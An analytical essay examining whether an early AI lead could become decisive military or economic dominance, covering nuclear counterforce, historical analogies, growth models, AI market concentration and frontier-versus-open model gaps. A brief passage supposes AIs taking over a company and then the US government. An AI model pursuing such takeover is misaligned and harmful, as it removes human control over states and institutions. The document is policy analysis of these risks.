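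But the coalition had already built its equipment in quantity and trained with it, whereas a superintelligence starts with only a design. Somebody then has to test the weapon, set up factories to make it, and train an army to use it. Fearon thinks each step involves thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and know different things. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* similarly predicts that AGI will bring strategic surprise only if a military has integrated it into its capabilities.

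Aschenbrenner argues that robots could overcome the shortage of factories, because once they can do factory work, they can build more factories. The leader could then produce billions of drones. He suggests that the economy might grow by tens of percent a year. At 30% a year, however, a country one year ahead of a rival on the same path would have an economy only 30% larger than the rival's. A short lead would bring overwhelming production only if growth, at least in weapons, were much faster than that, or if the rival failed to follow the same path.

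A drone army also has to keep replacing the drones it loses. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple nets. Weisiger concludes that the rate of resupply would limit even an army run by AGI. Fearon guesses that better surveillance and targeting will favour defenders, because an attacker has to cross open ground. The record so far is mixed. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but they also helped Ukraine stop Russian advances.

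Mitre distinguishes a sudden "wonder weapon" from a systemic shift, in which widespread use of AI gradually changes what wins wars. For example, finding things might become easier than hiding them, or numbers might come to matter more than precision. Whoever builds AGI first would benefit most from a wonder weapon, while a systemic shift would favor whoever adopts it best. Mitre says that adoption has historically mattered more than making the breakthrough. If he is right, a government that cuts safety to gain three months in the laboratory may be pursuing the less important advantage.

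### What an attacker would have to do about nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of a supposed decisive advantage, because a country can use them even when it is losing on every battlefield. Before they existed, Fearon writes, a conflict between great powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, but they can do little to make its government give up anything it considers vital.

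This protection depends on a "second strike", the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared with Winter-Levy on 80,000 Hours, described three ways an attacker could remove that ability. It could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a "splendid first strike", cut the links through which leaders order retaliation, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

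Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An AI might locate them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones, and satellites that detect surface wakes. The defender could respond by jamming the sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. It could also move its submarines out of reach of an enemy navy. Fearon relays a suggestion that Russia could keep some in Lake Baikal and the United States in Lake Superior.

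Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges and move at night or under cloud. AI is good at problems like finding these trucks in large numbers of satellite images. An attacker could bombard a whole area with nuclear warheads, so the AI would only need to narrow down the trucks' locations until the attacker had enough warheads to cover the remaining area. The defender can make this harder without advanced AI by building dummy trucks, hanging netting over roads, or driving faster.

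Cutting nuclear command links might delay retaliation without preventing it. The American command system has more than 150 components. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership appeared to be gone.

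Missile defences have about half an hour to intercept warheads that travel at 20 times the speed of sound and are mixed with decoys. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a shield that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's arsenal, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, and a desperate state might smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities.

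### How sure is sure enough

An attacker has to succeed against all of these weapons at once. Suppose a country has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 110 only about a third of the time. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it needs about a 99.95% chance against each one. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

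The chances of success against each target might not be independent. If one AI system tracks everything, it may find every target or be wrong about many at once, and the chance of complete success could then be close to 99%. But nobody could check this in advance, because the only full test is the attack itself. Even malware aimed at a rival's command network is hard to test, since a trial run could look like the start of a war. Lalwani asked what a president would do if advisers said that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with certainty. To believe them, the president would have to trust that the AI had correctly identified every decoy.

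The more damage an attacker would accept, the less certain of success it needs to be. One school of nuclear strategists thinks that destroying 90% of an arsenal is almost worthless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. Another, whose view has long influenced American policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If an attacker destroyed 295 of 300 missiles and its defences had a 90% chance of stopping each of the other five, it would have about a 59% chance of escaping unharmed. Few governments would start a war at those odds, but one that expected a rival to enslave it might consider doing so.

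The RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further and argues that combining the sensor data needed for such an attack may be computationally impossible, however good the AI. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. His argument depends only on leaders remaining uncertain, which seems much easier to defend.

### If AI makes weapons cheap

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the high cost of countering nuclear arsenals has protected them more than physical limits have. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is hopeless. AI could do most of the engineering and paperwork that make military equipment expensive, which Pimpale thinks could cut costs tenfold by the mid-2030s. The AI leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, along with fleets of radar and laser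 satellites to look for submarines and fleets of underwater drones to follow them. If interceptors cost $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the leader could counter each new missile for a tenth of its price.

That example depends on a hundredfold fall in the price of an interceptor. The tenfold fall that Pimpale predicts would bring the price to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the defender can add decoys for much less. Even a tenfold fall looks ambitious on his own evidence. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and administration made up roughly half to two thirds of spending, and production the rest. If AI did all the research and administration for free, costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach tenfold, production costs would also have to fall by between two thirds and four fifths. Pimpale expects some of that fall, because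 component prices include a lot of engineering and testing, but he doesn't show that production costs would fall far enough.

His argument about accuracy is more persuasive. Precise missiles could destroy silos with small warheads that produce little fallout. He estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, so leaders might find it less unthinkable. He draws on the accuracy research of the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. According to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, they said in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, and were still arguing in 2023 that technology was eroding deterrence. No state attempted a disarming strike in that time, which suggests that leaders are not readily persuaded to try one by better theoretical odds of success.

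Whether a capability lead becomes dominance depends largely on how long rivals have to respond. Satellites, interceptors and seabed sensors take years to build, and rivals can see them being deployed. Software that finds launchers in images a country already collects could improve overnight without anyone else knowing. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore regard a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in weeks or months, as the most dangerous case. Even then, the leading country's armed forces would have to change their plans and convince a president, which might take longer than the research.

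The defender's countermeasures also create dangers. A government that fears for its command links may let lower-ranking officers launch missiles, and missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents. Fearon thinks a planned surprise attack is less likely than a war that starts in a crisis because each side fears the other will strike first.

Nuclear deterrence also has limits, because most states have no nuclear weapons and nuclear powers won't risk destruction over every dispute. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory its opponent considers marginal, and he mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where better targeting might matter. A state with a lead in AGI could gain a great deal of power without a decisive strategic advantage.

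### The atomic monopoly and the conquistadors

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. Some senior officers favoured a preventive war around the time that monopoly ended, but the idea never got beyond exercises. Pimpale recounts Dwight Eisenhower's objection that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets". Winter-Levy thinks American leaders also did not want to be the aggressors in another war and believed the public would not tolerate such an attack. This episode is the best historical evidence that a country with an extraordinary weapon may choose not to use it for conquest.

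It is less clear that conquest was possible. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014), one reader argued that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities would not have crippled it, and its army might have overrun the rest of Europe. If that reply is right, the nuclear monopoly was never a decisive strategic advantage, and it is weak evidence of how somebody who had such an advantage would behave.

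The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires suggest the opposite. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each led a few hundred men against an empire of millions. Critics in the same discussion noted that European diseases killed many of the defenders, that the Spaniards took rulers hostage, and that many local people joined them against the old regime. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AGI could find allies too, and that it might advise one side in a human war and be in charge when the war ended.

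His answer is a good one, but it makes the conquests weak evidence that a modest technical lead is enough, because the Spaniards' weapons were only part of the reason they won. The conquests are better evidence that a small group can take over a large society by exploiting existing divisions. Unlike the Aztecs and Incas, who had no warning, a modern state would at least know that its rival was building AGI.

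### Whether gradual progress could be enough

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could gain such an advantage without the sudden leap that people often assume is necessary, even if AI progress resembled the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. On several occasions in the past 300 years, he claimed, the strongest country could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. For instance, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A 30-year lead then should be equivalent to a three-year lead if progress were 10 times faster, or a lead of about four months if it were 100 times faster. He put the chance that some project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

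Kokotajlo argued that the leading project would not have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, because it could use everyone else's published discoveries while keeping its own secret. Britain tried and failed to keep its industrial technology secret, but he thought a single company would leak less than a whole economy. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb.

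He later explained a serious mistake in this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the world produces 10 important ideas a year and one project is 30 ideas ahead, a three-year lead. If the world then starts producing 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it needs 300 secret ideas.

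A project that generates nearly all its own progress can accumulate ideas its rivals lack, and it does so faster as it speeds up. A project that gets 90% of its new ideas from public research mostly can't, since its rivals get those ideas too. Kokotajlo compares the second case to two cars with a strong wind behind both, where the first car's lead grows slightly in distance but shrinks sharply in time.

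He concluded that the more projects share in gradual progress, the less likely any one of them is to gain a decisive advantage. He still thought that a corporation doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have a large enough share to gain one, though that figure is a guess. The original argument regains much of its strength if the leading developers stop publishing and do most of their own research with their own AI.

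### Factories, allies and obedience

The most general objection to all the routes is that power takes more than intelligence. An army also needs steel, electricity, fuel, roads and allies. In Weisiger's view, even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time, because a sensible opponent avoids being predictable. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses where to attack by privately tossing a coin, so that no AI can work out the plan before the general gives the order.

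The usual reply is that a superintelligence could design the robots that build the factories and power stations, and could persuade people to help it. Fearon objects that if AGI may do anything physics allows, someone can always propose another capability, such as mind control, that defeats any defence, and then no policy is worth discussing. But the argument for dominance requires only that the leader build enough before its rivals can respond, and they might fail to respond for ordinary reasons such as disbelief or slow procurement.

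The second- and third-placed countries could also pool their chips and discoveries, and the leader would then have to stay ahead of their combined effort. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be harder to form than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. His argument was more plausible in 2019 than it is now, because AI systems do much of the research and countries can share a model more easily than a team.

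Winning a war would not guarantee control afterwards. The United States had overwhelming technical superiority in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger expects an occupation backed by AGI to meet at least as much nationalist resistance, partly because people would dismiss its messages as machine-made propaganda. The robotic police, constant surveillance and reliable lie detectors that Aschenbrenner describes might overcome this resistance. He is writing mainly about dictators controlling their own populations, but a foreign occupier with the same tools would lose far fewer soldiers, and such losses are one reason democracies give up.

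Deterrence does not prevent a takeover from within. Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the US government through AI-assisted lobbying, activism and some "skullduggery" rather than by fighting it, usually after AIs have taken over the company itself. Whoever succeeded would control the country's nuclear weapons without having to locate its submarines.

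## How an early lead could become lasting economic dominance

A country that leads in AI could also overtake its rivals peacefully, by becoming so much richer that they can no longer compete. Sytsma (2026) examines how this might happen in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, named for a state of the economy in which feedback keeps widening an early AI lead until rivals cannot catch up. The leader need not intend to dominate anyone, and Sytsma leaves open whether its wealth would bring military or political power. But the difference in resources could be very large. If a country had 100 times its rival's income and spent a tenth of it on AI hardware, its annual hardware spending would be ten times the rival's GDP.

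### How the gaps feed one another

Sytsma, an economist at RAND, models a leader and a follower, each of which can be a country or a bloc. The leader may be ahead in technology (how good its AI is), deployment (how widely its economy uses AI), hardware (the chips, data centres and electricity that run the AI) and capital (its other machines and buildings). Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, and about 0.7 means the leader's level is twice the follower's.

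Suppose first that hardware is plentiful. Let x be the technology gap and z the deployment gap. Once the initial head start has faded, their yearly rates of change are

change in x = λ₁x + βz

change in z = λ₂z + ρx.

If followers can copy technology and learn to use it, λ₁ and λ₂ are negative. At λ₁ = −0.14, for example, a technology gap would halve in about five years if nothing else affected it. The other two numbers work in the leader's favour. A country learns from using AI, and β measures how much this improves its technology. Better technology also gets used more, and ρ measures by how much. When λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, the gaps widen if

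βρ > λ₁λ₂

and close if βρ is smaller than λ₁λ₂.

Suppose the leader's gaps in AI quality and adoption start out equal, and copying shrinks each by 20% a year (λ₁ = λ₂ = −0.2). If each gap also adds 10% a year to the other (β = ρ = 0.1), both shrink by 10% a year. If each adds 30% (β = ρ = 0.3), both grow by 10% a year. A leader whose AI was 1.2 times as good and 1.2 times as widely used would then be 3.8 times ahead in both after 20 years, even though followers copy just as fast as in the first case. Sytsma calls this the deployment flywheel, and it doesn't require AI to improve itself.

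A shortage of hardware slows the flywheel because it limits how much AI the leader can run. But a richer country can buy more hardware. Sytsma uses μ for the strength of this effect and λ₃ for the rate at which followers close a hardware gap. If hardware is the bottleneck and capital adjusts quickly, the gaps widen when βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ). With λ₁ and λ₃ at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, this happens when β exceeds 0.2. With μ at 0.01, β would have to exceed 3.8, but the highest value Sytsma considers is 1.

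A μ of 0.1 means investing roughly 10% of GDP a year in AI infrastructure, which Sytsma compares to wartime mobilisation. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025 was a few tenths of a percent of GDP. At these rates of copying, achieving dominance through hardware would require far more investment than in 2025, even if countries learn a great deal from using AI.

### Four thousand simulated races

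Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, during which it pulled ahead of the follower in technology, deployment and hardware for reasons outside the model. In the most extreme case, this would leave it about seven times ahead in each. Capital adjusted quickly to differences in productivity in half the simulations and slowly in the rest.

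Sytsma labels simulations "DEA-100" if the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio. The table gives results for the shortest and longest head starts.

| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gap closes | Gap widens, but not to 100-fold | DEA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
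| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |

The gap closed in 21% of the 4,000 simulations and reached 100-fold in 51%. A longer head start made extreme dominance more common but hardly affected how often the gap closed. This is because, in the equations, the strength of the feedback determines whether a gap widens, and the initial lead affects only how large it becomes in 20 years.

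The simulations in the middle group count as cases of "decisive economic advantage" because the feedback favours the leader, but after 20 years the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's.

The 51% depends on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so it is not an estimate of how likely dominance is. The most important range is that of λ₁, from −0.3 to 0.5. A positive λ₁ means that a technology lead widens by itself, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. With every value in the range equally likely, about 2,500 simulations, or five eighths of the total, would have had an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached DEA-100, 1,942 had one. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and 2 through the deployment flywheel alone.

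An extreme lead (DEA-100) emerged within 20 years in about 78% of simulations with an intelligence explosion and about 5% of those without one. Someone who thought an intelligence explosion only 10% likely, but accepted all the other ranges, would put the chance of DEA-100 at about 13%. Sytsma is right that the economic route does not require an intelligence explosion, but it seldom led to extreme dominance without one.

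Even the 5% depends on generous assumptions about feedback. Sytsma found no evidence for estimating β or ρ and let each vary from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25. The product of λ₁ and λ₂ can't exceed 0.108 when both are negative. A typical draw of the parameters therefore favours the leader unless hardware runs short.

The upper limit for λ₁ is also doubtful. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software progress adds 1.4 a year to the logarithm of efficiency, and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, which gives the leader an extra 4.2 a year. Sytsma then assumes that half of this matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the resulting lead survives copying, which leaves about 0.5. But this is a fixed amount added to the gap each year, which makes the gap grow linearly, whereas λ₁ multiplies the existing gap, so a positive λ₁ makes it grow exponentially.

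### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma also simulated what happens if the follower responds once the leader's income is five times its own. One policy, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies, which slows its research and hardware investment. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits the use of the leader's AI in third countries. The table shows how often each policy prevented simulations that would otherwise have reached DEA-100 from doing so within 20 years.

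| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

In simulations of an intelligence explosion, acting early helped more than acting forcefully. Strong denial succeeded about a quarter of the time if it began early, but its success rate fell quickly as the gap grew. Sytsma concludes that timing may matter more than intensity in general, but this fits the other simulations less well. In those, moving from weak to strong denial at the same fivefold gap tripled the success rate. These success rates come from only about 80 simulations.

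The follower would likely also struggle to carry out such a policy. With a fifth of the leader's income, it would have to cut the leader off from chips, even though the leader would probably have more influence over the countries that make them. Sytsma assumes the effects of each policy, for instance that medium denial reduces learning from use by a fifth, but doesn't examine whether any government could achieve them. Real export controls mostly work in the other direction, with the United States restricting what China can buy.

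### What the equations leave out

The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. If people remain necessary for some tasks, additional AI adds less to output, which weakens the feedback while AI use is still modest. Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage would still be possible, though probably on a different timetable. The model also holds λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ constant. If followers catch up faster the further behind they are, because they have more to copy, a gap that grows without limit in the model might settle at a large but finite size.

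Sytsma's model also excludes alignment failures, misuse and loss of control, a more serious omission for analyzing a race because haste never sets the leader back. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) considers different levels of damage from AI accidents and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could become decisive. If so, a country that could keep using AI after a serious failure might overtake one that had deployed it sooner and then had to stop.

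### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson makes a simpler argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Two economies that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size forever. If one produces 60 and the other 40, and both grow by 5% a year, the larger will still have 60% of the total in a century. Davidson thinks AGI could change this because countries could use their output to make more AI systems and robots, which are a kind of labour. More output would mean more labour, and growth could become faster and faster. (Most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth much, as he acknowledges.)

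If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, the larger economy pulls further ahead. Suppose each country's annual growth rate is its output divided by 1,000. A leader with an output of 60 then starts out growing at 6% a year, and a follower with an output of 40 at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
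| 0 | 60 | 6% | 40 | 4% | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 15% | 67 | 7% | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 60% | 100 | 10% | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 150% | 111 | 11% | 93% |

Both countries follow the same rule. The follower's economy never shrinks, but it becomes a tiny part of the whole. The formula gives the leader infinite output before year 17, so it must stop holding at some point. The leader's eventual share depends on how fast growth becomes before shortages of energy or materials stop it. Davidson thinks output would have to double at least every couple of years.

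Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all countries got AGI at once and the others traded with each other, the remaining three quarters would outgrow the United States. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson finds it plausible that AGI would raise the leader's share above half. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, it would be about 70% of the world total. But Britain began with a very small share, so its growth is weak evidence about whether a country that already produces a quarter could do the same.

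A bloc of countries might gain lasting economic dominance more easily than a single country, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output. However, the bloc would have to give up some trade, and no country can yet make advanced chips by itself. Davidson replies that a leader growing extremely fast could accept a temporary loss or separate from its rivals gradually.

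He takes the spread of technology more seriously. Others can copy what the leader has to discover, by taking apart its robots and chips or by training their own AI on the output of its models. In a LessWrong discussion of the article, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that leaks would nearly stop once AI did the research, because no humans would know the secrets. The commenter thought even a small nation with a head start of a few years, or perhaps only months, could then outgrow everyone else, provided that nobody attacked or embargoed it. The argument about leaks may be true of research methods, but it is less convincing for products, which buyers can examine.

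American companies would also have strong reasons to use their AI abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and an AI that can run factories is worth more when there are more factories to run. Davidson imagines American AI showing German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build more robots, and the new industry would grow in Germany. American companies might end up owning much of it, but the German government could tax, regulate or seize it. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid its own companies from making very profitable sales.

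Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the United States and its allies are the most likely to make such an effort, by extending their export controls on chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. The members of any such bloc would have to trust one another, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25.

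The others could also catch up once the leader reached the physical limits of technology and stopped growing. Davidson answers that the leader might by then have claimed resources that nobody owns. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest would have an enormous and possibly permanent advantage. But this assumes that its rivals would not stop it. If countries claimed resources in space in proportion to their economies, the leader would keep its share without increasing it.

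A single company would find this much harder. Davidson imagines one that owns $1 trillion worth of factories and robots and has nine months before its rivals match its AI. To own more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, it would have to double its stock every month. He expected each doubling to take about a year soon after AGI, so the process would take almost nine years. He later considered faster doubling more plausible, because AI software might improve a great deal before the company began to build.

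### Why AI might have few suppliers

A company could dominate the AI market without outgrowing the rest of the world economy. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) gives several reasons to expect few suppliers. Training a leading model is very expensive, but running it for one more customer is cheap, so a large company can spread the cost of training over more sales. The same model can write code, plan holidays and offer health advice, which gives companies that cover many uses an advantage over specialists.

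Spending on computing power to train the leading models had been roughly tripling every year. If revenue grows more slowly than spending, the market can support fewer and fewer developers. For example, if costs triple each year while revenue only doubles, a market that can support nine developers could support six a year later and four the year after that. If revenue grows as fast as costs, the number need not fall.

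Data from users may also help the leader, since a company can train its next model on how people use the current one. Korinek and Vipra don't consider this the main source of better models. Additional data also becomes less useful as a company collects more, which can favour companies that are behind. People gain little when others use the same chatbot, whereas they gain a lot when their friends join the same social network. The leader benefits more from habit, because many users never try a competitor.

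Korinek and Vipra also warn that a market can be fiercely competitive for years and then become a monopoly. Many online platforms lost money competing until one or a few survived and raised prices. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research could pull ahead in a similar way.

In late 2024, the market showed no sign of an early lead becoming lasting dominance. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's company xAI had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding. Prices had fallen so far that many observers thought they barely covered the cost of running the models.

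### Concentrated, but not winner-take-all

The AI market in 2025 and 2026 was concentrated, with a few companies making most of the sales. It was not winner-take-all, which would mean that one company made nearly all the sales and the others couldn't displace it.

Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* estimates that in the first quarter of 2026 Anthropic received 31.4% of language model revenue, OpenAI 29.0%, Google 12.1% and Microsoft 7.2%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly. Counterpoint's shares give about 2,075, as would a market split equally among roughly five companies.

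Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports a similar index of 2,086 in early 2026, down from 4,558 three years earlier. Du does not explain where the market shares come from, and some differ greatly from Counterpoint's. For example, DeepSeek's share is 13% in Du's figures and 0.2% in Counterpoint's. DeepSeek's low prices may explain part of the difference, because a large share of use would bring in little revenue.

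Estimates of what businesses spend on AI disagree as well. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's share of this spending fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. These figures seem to come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by another venture capital firm, a16z, still puts OpenAI's share at about 56%. However, both sources show Anthropic gaining on OpenAI. OpenAI was first to the market but lost ground quickly, so it did not have a winner-take-all advantage.

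The best evidence on how long a lead in sales lasts comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between companies' models by changing one line of code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracks the models sold there from February 2024 to October 2026. A typical leading model lost half of its share of revenue within 12 weeks of becoming established and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share. Sales remained highly concentrated even as the leading models changed, with the ten best-selling models taking 88% of paid revenue in a typical week.

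A company's position lasts longer than any one of its models, because it uses what it learns from one to build the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this accumulated ability loses roughly 40% to 50% of its value a year. A single model declines much faster, but a developer that stopped improving would still fall behind within a few years. They also found that leading models lost their share fastest in programming and did not lose any in translation.

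OpenRouter's customers switch providers unusually easily, and large companies with negotiated contracts mostly buy elsewhere. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* reports that only 11% of business teams changed providers in a year, while 66% moved to a newer model from the same provider. But businesses often add a second supplier without dropping the first, so a newcomer can grow even when few customers leave. Individual users have moved more slowly than developers. According to AIMultiple's *LLM market share*, OpenAI's share of visits to AI websites fell from 71% in November 2025 to 55% in August 2026, but it was still well ahead.

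Price competition has been strongest among cheaper models. Du calculates that the price of processing text fell about 600-fold between OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a far more capable model, in 2025. The price of the most advanced models showed no clear downward trend. Customers who need the best model will pay for it, so being ahead is profitable even if the lead is short.

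Models that anyone can download put further pressure on prices. They processed about a fifth of all text on OpenRouter in mid-2025. By July 2026, the private models of the four leading American developers had only 23% of the traffic, although their total use was still growing, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The four developers did not necessarily lose most of their revenue. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of OpenRouter, found that customers tended to use private models for valuable tasks and downloadable ones for large volumes of cheaper work.

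These figures cover only models that companies chose to sell, so they leave out any better model a developer kept for its own research. They are therefore good evidence that selling AI first does not secure a lasting lead, but weaker evidence about what would happen once AI can do most AI research.

Competition among companies can also hide a national lead. American companies received about 84% of the revenue in Counterpoint's total, which includes unnamed developers, and Chinese companies received about 12%. In Sytsma's model, the income of a whole country or bloc pays for more hardware, so it doesn't matter whether one American company earns the money or five do. But worldwide revenue from language models was only about $21 billion in that quarter. Even with most of that revenue, the United States was adding well under 1% to its GDP, far too little to cause the divergence Sytsma describes.

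## How long leads last in practice

A lead in AI can turn into military or economic dominance only if rivals stay behind long enough. So far, rivals have usually matched each new level of ability within months, at least among released models.

### Measured gaps

Researchers often measure leads by comparing the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, with the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a common index and looked for the first publicly available closed model to match it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

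The length of the gap depends on the end date used. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi's weights, but 52 days if counted to 23 October, when customers could already use the model through Moonshot's own service (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). After the weights came out, the gap grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared.

Average leads are steadier than individual ones. The research group Epoch AI found that open models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it had found a lag of about three months, according to *Open-weight models*, a list of its results. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That gap ranged from four to 14 months, and every model at the frontier was American.

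The leading American companies are closer to one another. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's best model tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which was less than two months old.

All these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this the backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two can differ a lot if the leader has just made a big jump.

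*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the hacking abilities of closed models that were four to seven months older. But in April two newer closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever observed, and nobody knew how soon an open model would match them. Amodei had said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

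Zhipu took about five months to follow Anthropic's Mythos Preview with a model that was also good at building complete cyberattacks on its own, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported for Anthropic in September in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI then found, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that the open Kimi model performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three new tests, though neither could finish AISI's hardest test.

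### Why the figures differ

How far models lag varies by skill. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found a gap about twice as long as Raschka's. Barry measured only cyber skills. GLM-5.3 was the best open model at them at the time because Moonshot had not yet released Kimi's weights.

Part of a gap in hacking ability may also be deliberate. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi's training because it planned to release the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the announcement. This lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own exploit-writing test from 90.5% to 81.0%.

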